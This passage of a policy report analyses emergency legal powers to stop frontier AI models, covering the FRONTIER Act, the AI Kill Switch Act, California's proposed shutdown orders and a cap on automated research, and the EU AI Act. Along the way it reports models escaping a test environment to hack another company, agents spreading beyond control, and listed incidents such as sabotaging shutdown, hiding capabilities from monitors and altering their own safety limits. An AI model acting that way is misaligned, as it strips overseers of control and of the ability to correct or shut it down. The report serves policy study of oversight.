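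The government also needs practice. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise run four times, with different groups playing the president's senior national security advisers. The players first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it and were spreading worldwide. While the players disagreed about who was responsible, they favoured incompatible responses, because a plan for dealing with China is of little use against software nobody controls. They wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and said the United States did not have one.

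The exercise shows what sensible people would want to know in a crisis, but no participant had to find or switch off a real server. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for containing an AI after control has failed and observes that very little research covers this stage. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers hold regular exercises of their own. A useful exercise would include stopping a real training run. An engineer could cancel the run without warning and restart it an hour later from the checkpoint, while inspectors timed how long they took to confirm that it had stopped. At Abilene's speed, the lost hour would be about 1% of a run of 10^26 operations.

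## Federal bills for emergency orders, July to November 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. A test environment is closed off from other networks so that a model can attempt dangerous tasks without harming anyone. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). OpenAI had limited the launch of that model's family at the government's request weeks earlier.

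On July 23, within days of the disclosure, members of the House introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary order a developer to stop a model. The incident drew attention to both bills, but work on them had begun earlier. The AI Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, apparently before the disclosure. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the new version, reports seven weeks of work between the draft and the FRONTIER Act, and describes the act as the core of the draft without its sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

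### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026. It has five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of the bill sets ordinary requirements, such as published safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, but Section 8 contains the emergency power.

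The July text, which the sponsors updated in November, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power, in Section 8, would cover training runs and internal use of models not released to customers. The ban in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 applied only to deployment.

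A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon in a way that isn't publicly available, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, so section 8 would probably not restrain a project that officials had taken over.

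The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk must be close but the disaster need not be. A model that could help someone make a pathogen next year arguably presents a risk today. On that reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and a company would argue that Congress must have meant the word to have some effect.

Commerce could issue narrow orders. For example, it could let a company keep selling a model but forbid the company to use it for AI research, or it could allow hacking tests only on machines with no outside connection. The second kind of order would have been an obvious choice after the Hugging Face incident.

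An order takes effect when Commerce serves it on the developer. It also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts together with them. This wording resembles the federal courts' rule on injunctions, and it would help Commerce enforce orders at rented data centres. If Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop a job at Colossus 1, it could also notify the site's owner, SpaceXAI, which would then risk breaking the law by keeping the job running.

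A company might try to evade an order by changing the model slightly and renaming it. Section 8 therefore extends an order to any version made by modifying the model's weights, for instance through fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or merging with another model. An order also covers any later model trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs. This could cover many models, because developers now routinely train new models on text and solutions that older ones produced. A company under an order might have to show where the training data for each of its later models came from, while a competitor that had independently copied the model's answers could carry on.

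### From a provisional order to a court

To stop the company in Texas, Commerce would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. Commerce must normally warn the company and let it fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce must decide within thirty days of the request.

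Commerce chooses the hearing officer, but it must show the company all the information it relied on and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase. In federal procurement rules, where it is the standard for suspending contractors, it means roughly enough information to support a reasonable belief.

A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. If the company asks for a hearing on the first day, Commerce has to decide by about day 30, and the order lapses a week after the decision unless Commerce has issued a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that includes the facts behind it. Commerce could therefore stop the Texas run for up to 135 days before it needed a new finding. It can renew the order repeatedly, for 90 days at a time, if it makes a new finding about the current facts each time.

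No court could review a provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one, except on claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A claim that officials were punishing a company for its speech, which won Anthropic its case in California, doesn't clearly fit that exception. A judge might hear it anyway, because judges are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims altogether. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the evidence might never come before a judge. The June controls on Fable lasted eighteen days, so Commerce could have imposed and lifted them within the provisional period.

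Congress would find out much sooner, because Commerce would have to send every order to four congressional committees within three days. Commerce would only be required to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, and it could redact them. It would also have to lift an order once the danger had passed, and respond within 14 days to a company's request to lift one.

After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge would ask whether the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. This test favours the government, but companies would still get more review than they normally can under the DPA or the export control act.

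Each day of a violation can bring a civil fine of up to $10 million. Assuming $2 per chip per hour, running a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, about half the maximum fine. A company close to developing something very valuable might decide to pay the fine. Its executives would worry more about prison, since wilful violations carry sentences of up to ten years.

Commerce would also need people who can judge such risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new under secretary for AI security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license outside auditors. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary before making a finding but could overrule them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for creating the post only through a definition. The July text dropped the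 earlier draft's authorisation of $100 million a year for three years and its higher pay for technical experts, and it doesn't mention CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. It also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, although employees are the most likely to know about a dangerous internal model.

### The clause that binds the president

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable, and the company could sue.

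This would substantially change the argument about the Texas run. A president who used IEEPA, the Communications Act or a claim of inherent power to stop the run because the model was dangerous would be defying an express act of Congress. Under Jackson's scheme from the steel case, presidential power is at its lowest in that situation.

Officials could still give a different reason. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that Anthropic's models would reach foreign military intelligence services, and a DPA order could cite the Pentagon's need for chips. Section 8 covers actions that rest "in substantial part" on the danger of the model, so a judge could question the official reason, but the company would need evidence of the real one. Declaring a request like the NSA's unenforceable would also change nothing if nobody was enforcing it.

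The clause also conflicts with the other July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would bar any other law from authorising such an order unless that law expressly referred to section 8, and the Act doesn't. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company could challenge a Homeland Security shutdown order on this basis. The government would answer that Homeland Security acts because an incident has already happened, not because of an imminent risk. But the main reason to shut a model down after an incident is that it might do the same thing again.

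### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote their bill mainly for models already in use. A covered company would have to keep the technical means to stop inference, cut off all users or selected accounts, and shut the model down. Unlike the California bill vetoed in 2024, theirs would also let an official order a shutdown.

That power belongs to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The secretary can use it after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists four kinds:

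- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It escapes control, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

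Only the criterion about deaths and damage requires any harm, so a coding agent that deleted a file and hid this from a monitor would technically qualify. However, an order has to be proportionate to the incident, and a shutdown is not the only remedy. For a deleted file, Homeland Security might suspend one account.

None of this counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately provoke a model to find its flaws. The exemption makes sense, because companies would test less if they faced a shutdown order every time a test revealed bad behaviour. But the Hugging Face incident began in a test environment. The government could argue that the test ended once the models reached another company's systems. That is probably the better reading, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. A developer could reply that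 a model that breaks out to complete its test is still pursuing its assigned goal.

The June order fits the bill's terms even less well. Lieu's office complains that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic and says the bill addresses the problem. But Amazon's researchers had found a way for people to misuse Fable, and Fable itself had not killed anyone, hidden anything or escaped. The bill might not have covered either of the two incidents its sponsors cite.

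Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no expiry date, and the bill does not require Homeland Security to lift one when the danger has passed. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, which sided with the Pentagon in September, within 60 days of the order. It would not have to wait for a final order, which the FRONTIER Act would require.

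The bill also doesn't count a violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown system failed in a real emergency could therefore escape a fine.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A determination that a covered incident has occurred |
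| Activities covered | Development, deployment and internal use | Inference and user access; the text doesn't mention training |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations of training | Computing power worth more than $100 million |
| Companies covered | Any developer of such a model | Companies that offer such a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Who decides | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security |
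| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit |
| Review | Hearing at Commerce; courts only after a final order, except for some constitutional claims | Petition to the department, and to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison | Up to $20 million a day; no prison |

### Three test cases

The case closest to an intelligence explosion is a model that a company keeps internal and uses to do most of its AI research. Section 8 covers internal use, so Commerce would have the authority in principle. But Commerce would have to connect the research to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage through the kinds of conduct in the definition, which don't include speeding up research. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast would not be enough. Commerce would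 need some sign that, for example, the model was evading its developer's control or helping to develop weapons.

Homeland Security would have an even weaker case against such a model. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a covered system to others, and nobody outside the company can use this one. Government lawyers could argue that the Act covers the company because of its public models, and that an incident may then involve any large model it runs. But a model that does research very quickly and obeys every instruction has not caused a covered incident.

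It is unclear whether an emergency order could cover an unfinished training run, because the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If the Texas company plans a run of 3×10^26 operations on its 100,000 chips, it will pass the threshold after about 29 days, and until then it can argue that no frontier model exists. Commerce would reply that a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it has "initiated the training" of such a model. It could add that a power over development would be of little use if it began only when much of the development was over. Commerce probably has the better argument. The problem may not arise if the company is giving an existing model more training, because the bill also counts the operations in the original run.

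Evidence would be harder to find, because nobody knows yet what the finished model will be able to do. Commerce might rely on tests of a saved checkpoint or the behaviour of the company's previous model.

The AI Kill Switch Act barely covers training runs. Homeland Security could try to argue that stopping one is a "proportionate" action after an incident, but every power the bill lists concerns inference, users or shutting down a system. The bill's exemption covers testing but not training, so a company can claim it if a model breaks out of the company's systems during an evaluation, while the same breakout during training may count as a covered incident.

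Lieu and Moran wrote their bill with a deployed model that resists shutdown in mind. Under their bill, interfering with a shutdown instruction is enough to count as a covered incident, and Homeland Security could order a full shutdown the same day. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would also have to find a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or very large damage. That would be easy if the model helped run power stations, but harder if it only answered questions about recipes.

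If the resisting model is new, its developer has a technical defence against Homeland Security. The revenue test is based on what "such technology" earned in the previous calendar year, and a model launched in March earned nothing the year before. The department would reply that the phrase means the company's large models in general. It could settle the question by regulation, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

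Neither bill deals well with the Brown University white paper's example of a mid-sized firm running its own adapted copy of a frontier model in rented space. The firm probably earns too little for the AI Kill Switch Act to apply. A FRONTIER order would cover the adapted copy but bind only the original developer and people acting together with it, unless a court decides that the firm is also a frontier developer.

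### Whether 10^26 is still the right threshold

Commerce can use section 8 only against models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in Biden's 2023 reporting rule. As methods improve, a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models that matter. If a new method halved the computation needed, a developer could match a model trained with 1.8×10^26 operations using only 9×10^25, which is below the threshold. This is a realistic possibility, since METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration.

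Commerce would then have no power under section 8 to stop one of the most capable models in the world, even if it concluded that the model was about to cause a catastrophe. The company would only have to produce its computing records. Commerce could not correct this by regulation, because the bill lets the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. The drafters seem to have worried that cheaper computing would bring small, harmless developers under the law, but they made no provision for better methods that let developers build capable models with less computing.

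The rule on derived models would help a little, because it applies to "any model" whatever its size. An order against a very large model would also cover a small model that the company later trained on the large model's outputs, but not one it had trained that way before the order.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at current market rates. At the assumed $2 an hour, that buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7.2×10^25 operations if each chip works at the speed assumed for the Texas cluster. This is somewhat lower than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If the hourly price fell by half, the threshold would rise to about 1.4×10^26 operations, so cheaper computing would leave more models outside this bill too.

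But Homeland Security must review its definition every year and consider capabilities, so the department could extend the definition to powerful models that used less than $100 million of computing power. The bill also counts computing power used to "develop" a system, which arguably includes failed experiments as well as the final training run.

Congress could replace the 10^26 threshold with a test of capabilities. The usual objection is that nobody can test an untrained model. That is a good objection to a permit rule, which applies before training starts. It matters less for an emergency order, because officials would act only when they already had evidence about a particular model. Congress could keep the threshold for routine audits and reports and remove it from section 8, where the required finding of catastrophic risk already limits the power. The drawback is that any AI company,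 however small, could then receive an order.

### The SAFE AI Act and the new Congress

On November 19, three other House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and bring in outsiders to check their work. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would also create "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If the final text has no casualty figure, that wording could cover cases below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries. The wording also seems to require that the danger itself be close, which the FRONTIER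 Act's definition of "imminent" arguably doesn't.

Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, whereas the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text.

None of the three bills has become law. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act, where a committee would amend the bill and vote on it. Subramanyam also wanted to add language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). If the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, they will expire and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

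Democrats will control both houses from January. The FRONTIER Act has a detailed emergency procedure that legislators could copy into other bills, but its main sponsor will be in the minority, and its limits on state law may lose it Democratic votes. The SAFE AI Act would avoid the dispute over state law. The AI Kill Switch Act is short enough for Congress to attach to a larger bill, and the idea is popular. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though a question about whether companies should be able to switch off their own models was likely to get broad support.

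Any of these bills would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Section 8 would be awkward for Trump to sign because it would take away other ways of stopping a dangerous model, possibly including the export controls that the administration used in June. In return, the administration would get an explicit power to stop a training run, and the courts could do very little about its use for the first 45 days.

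## California's plan for shutdown orders, September to November 2026

California may create a shutdown power before Congress does. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency. It recommends emergency shutdown orders for dangerous models and a limit on how far companies may automate AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based in the state. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature passes a bill.

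In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a "full shutdown" duty. In September 2026, after AI agents had attacked the systems of governments, banks and companies, he signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Four outside experts advised the agency, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

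### What SB 53 and SB 813 require

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. *SB 53* also requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

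California therefore already receives some information about models that no customer has seen. If a developer reports that its newest internal model has been deceiving the people who monitor it, the Office of Emergency Services can read the report, but the company can keep using the model. The attorney general could sue if the company had violated its published framework, which the company wrote itself.

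Legislators deliberately left a halt power out of SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom had a working group draw up a policy framework, and SB 53 followed its advice. A committee analysis, *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), calls the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". A July 2025 version would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down in a critical incident. The committee noted that this was "a disclosure requirement only". A developer without that ability could have complied by saying so.

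SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. A verifier under these laws can find that a model is unsafe but has no power to stop it.

An older law, the California Emergency Services Act, does let the governor proclaim an emergency when there is extreme peril to people or property, and it names cyberterrorism as a possible cause. Newsom used the act in March 2020 to order Californians to stay at home, which closed most workplaces. It also lets the governor commandeer private property if the state pays its reasonable value. An AI agent that was shutting down hospitals would probably justify a proclamation, but a training run that might produce such an agent next month would be much harder to use as grounds, because the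 peril has to exist already.

### The proposed shutdown order

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a plan under which companies would first have to develop containment protocols for shutting down their models and have those protocols verified. The state could then order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, a stricter requirement than the one in the July 2025 draft. A convincing demonstration would have to include a drill on real systems.

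Accounts differ on what would trigger the power. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that it would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone awry. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026), says the plan would let officials intervene in a company's work if they determine that its models are "at risk of going rogue".

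Under the first description, officials could order a shutdown only after something has gone wrong and the company has refused to fix it. That protects a company that cooperates, but officials could lose hours establishing that it has refused. It also wouldn't cover a company that was willing to stop its model but couldn't. The second description would let officials act on a risk alone, and could cover a model still in training. Legislators will have to choose between the two or combine them. One workable combination would be an order to correct the problem, followed by a shutdown order if the company fails to do so for any reason.

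A bill would also have to name the official who decides whether to order a shutdown. The Office of Emergency Services is the natural candidate, since it already receives the SB 53 reports and the agency consulted it on the recommendations. But it mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, so it would need staff who can judge claims about a model's behaviour.

If an order takes effect immediately, courts can review it only afterwards. California's general law on agency hearings offers a possible model for such orders. An agency that has adopted the law's emergency procedure by regulation can issue a temporary decision to address an immediate danger to public safety. It must start a hearing within ten days, and the company can go to court straight away. A company would have considerably less protection under the FRONTIER Act, where most challenges must wait for a final order.

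Anthropic wants a judge involved earlier. In an October 15 letter to Newsom, it wrote that officials should be able to seek court orders blocking the release of models that pose a "serious risk", according to *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* (Rozen, 2026). This would have forced the government to show its evidence in a case like Fable's, but it would not restrict internal use.

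Other recommendations would help officials find out about an emergency. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and whistleblower protections would cover contractors and former employees. State-licensed independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and the state might assign them so that companies no longer chose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they want to keep working with, Lost Coast Outpost reports.

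### A cap on recursive self-improvement

The report's most unusual proposal is a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The idea already had support inside the industry. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

Unlike a shutdown order, a cap applies to an activity, whichever model carries it out. The imaginary developer with three models does most of its research with the second, which runs only inside the company. If officials halt that model, the company can move the research to the weaker model it sells to the public and continue more slowly. Switching models would not get around a cap. But a cap would not stop a dangerous model that stayed within it, and an agent breaking into other companies' computers needs very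 few chips.

The governor's office defines recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If this were the legal test, a company could easily avoid it by having one engineer approve each step. Google DeepMind's research would fall outside the definition however fast it progressed, because people still guide or contribute to most of its code changes.

Computing power is easier to measure. Developers would have to disclose how much of it they use to automate AI development. If California based the cap on that figure, a company with 100,000 chips might have to limit automated research to 10,000 of them. Inspectors would need the company's job records to check this, as they would for an order against a single training run, because power readings would not show what the chips were being used for.

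The cap's effect would also depend heavily on whether it covered only the AI agents or also the experiments they design. The table applies Cotra's simple model to a developer whose overall pace has doubled. In that model, better methods depend equally on research labour and experiments. The table assumes that training compute, which used to supply half of all progress, keeps growing at its old rate.

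| Effect of the cap | Progress in methods (old rate = 1) | Overall pace (old rate = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Research labour falls by half | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Labour and experiments both fall by half | 1.5 | 1.25 |

A cap on the agents alone would therefore have to be severe, cutting this developer's research labour to a ninth to return it to its old pace. Capping experiments as well would work better, but it would also restrict research that people do themselves, including safety research. Better methods would weaken a cap on chips, just as they would weaken the FRONTIER Act's fixed threshold, so officials would have to keep lowering the cap.

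A proposed ballot measure would instead create a state commission to regulate frontier AI companies, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*. Companies would have to notify the commission before expanding their models' capabilities, and it could delay the expansion in limited circumstances. It could also issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. This approach would target the result of the research directly, but someone would have to predict that result before the work was done.

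### Support and likely opposition

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, called the recommendations "a starting point" and promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). He made no such promise about the cap. His campaign's *Artificial Intelligence* page had promised guardrails, with input from industry, for AI that "accelerates dangerous capabilities or operates beyond human oversight".

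Safety groups were delighted. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had expected the kill-switch section to be "silly", but found that it gave useful advice on how shutdown powers should work. Bullock read the proposal on self-improvement as a ban, which is stronger than the "cap" the governor described. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers instead of waiting.

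AVERI also welcomed a change in which companies the law covers. A company that invests heavily in AI research would count as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. This would close an important gap in SB 53, under which a well-funded company that sells nothing and uses its models only for research could escape the strictest duties.

All this praise comes from a page that the governor's office compiled, so it reveals little about the opposition. Several of the people on the page also have a stake in the result. Andrew Freedman, for example, leads Fathom, which campaigned for the independent verifiers in SB 813.

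The companies are unlikely to take a single position. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged by the report's treatment of issues such as independent evaluation. His statement wasn't an endorsement of shutdown orders. Anthropic has also split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

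Civil-liberties lawyers would have good reason to object to a power that one official can use immediately. An order against a public model would also raise the First Amendment argument again. Companies may doubt that the state would be neutral. In the week Newsom released the report, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. A bill that passes by simple majority in the regular 2027 session would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. An urgency bill takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

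### How far a state's power reaches

If the company with the training run in Texas has its headquarters in San Francisco, California officials can serve an order on its managers and on the engineers who control the run from California. If those people disobeyed a court order to comply, a state judge could fine or jail them for contempt. The officials can't enter the data centre or cut its power, so their power depends heavily on where people work. If the company and its staff were all in Texas, California could ban the sale of the finished model to Californians but would have little hold over the training.

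The company would argue that California was regulating business in another state. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is almost always invalid if it affects conduct in other states.

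That ruling helps California, but the pork law applied to sales inside the state, and a halt order would stop work in Texas. A 2015 decision by the federal appeals court that covers California is closer to that situation. The state had required art sellers living in California to pay the artist a royalty, even when the sale took place elsewhere. The court struck down the requirement for sales outside the state, finding that the seller's residence was not a sufficient connection to California.

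California could reply that the Supreme Court's pork decision has weakened the art ruling, and that its order would apply to what engineers do in San Francisco. It would also say that a model able to attack computers anywhere threatens Californians wherever it runs. This reply is fairly strong if the people running the job are in California, but weak if the company only has its legal headquarters there. The judge might also weigh the harm to users in the other 49 states, who would lose the service without a say in the decision.

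Federal preemption is the greater threat to the plan. A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds including interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal rules. The order can lead to lawsuits, but a president can't cancel a state law by executive order.

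Anthropic has asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passes a "rigorous" federal law on "catastrophic AI risks", according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

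The FRONTIER Act would do neither. Its section 9 would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, so even if California kept a power to order shutdowns, it would lose much of the information it needs to use it. A company would also argue that a state shutdown order bypasses the procedure Congress had written for the Commerce Department. California could answer that the bill's exclusivity clause binds only federal officials.

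In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in 1983, but only because it accepted that the state was worried about cost. Congress had reserved radiation safety to the federal government, so the same moratorium would have failed if California had imposed it for safety. If Congress reserved catastrophic AI risk in the same way, California could not use that risk to justify stopping a model, even though it is the state's reason for wanting to do so.

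The president might be able to override a California order without any new law. If the compulsory powers in the DPA are in force, an agency could place a rated order for access to the model that California had shut down. The company would have to fill the order, and federal law would prevail over the state's. A halt that depended on California alone would therefore last only as long as the federal government allowed it.

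## Emergency powers in the EU, the UK and China, up to December 2026

The EU, the UK and China all have laws or rules that mention AI, but these mainly cover models that customers can already use. To stop an unfinished training run, an official would probably have to rely on a general emergency law or, in China, an informal instruction to the company.

### The EU's power over models on the market

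The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had sole power to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the usual American threshold, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach it in about three days. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. CSIS finds that EU law covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

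Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect their weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can take several steps if it suspects a problem.

| Step | What the Commission can do | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers | The Commission sets the deadline, which could be a day or several weeks |
| Evaluation | Test the model, with access to its source code if necessary | No limit in the act; probably weeks or months |
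| Hearing | Let the company respond to a proposed measure | At least ten working days, unless the matter is urgent |
| Measure | Require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | No deadline in the act |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Probably months, since the company can first answer preliminary findings |

In an emergency, the Commission could argue that it may withdraw a model without evaluating it first, and hear the company afterwards. The AI Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can make a developer reduce a systemic risk, but the clause on restricting or withdrawing a model has no such condition. The company would reply that the harsher measure should not need less evidence than the milder one. No court has decided this yet.

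Under the act, the Commission may "request" these measures, but it can fine a company that ignores a request. A company with annual revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. However, the act sets no daily penalty for continued refusal and gives the Commission no power to enter a data centre. The company can challenge a measure in the EU's General Court, but the measure stays in force unless the court suspends it.

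The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission impose temporary measures before it finishes an investigation, but the AI Act gives it no equivalent power over general-purpose models. The Commission has acted quickly under the Digital Services Act. In April 2024 it gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over a risk assessment for a new app that paid people to watch videos. Five days later it threatened to suspend the payments, and two days after that TikTok suspended them itself.

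### Whether the EU could stop a training run

The Commission has limited power over the imaginary developer's three models. It can have the first, which is public, taken off the European market.

The EU's AI Act mostly doesn't cover the half-trained model. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and a separate exemption covers research, testing and development before that point. The Commission may still learn about the training run, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and developers usually know this before training ends. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so the Commission can argue that some duties apply during training. But its strongest measures restrict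 access to the market, and this model isn't on the market.

The Commission's position would be stronger if the developer were further training a model it already sells. The developer's duties explicitly include reducing risks that come from a model's development, and the Commission could argue that pausing training is one way to reduce them.

The second model, which runs only inside the company, probably falls outside the act too. According to the act's preamble, a model does not count as being on the market if its developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only does AI research seems to meet these conditions. If it also wrote the security filters for the public product, the Commission could call it essential to that product. That argument would be weak for most research models,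 but it may get stronger each year as companies rely on their internal models for more of the work.

CSIS notes that the shutdown duty in California's vetoed bill went well beyond anything negotiators considered for the AI Act.

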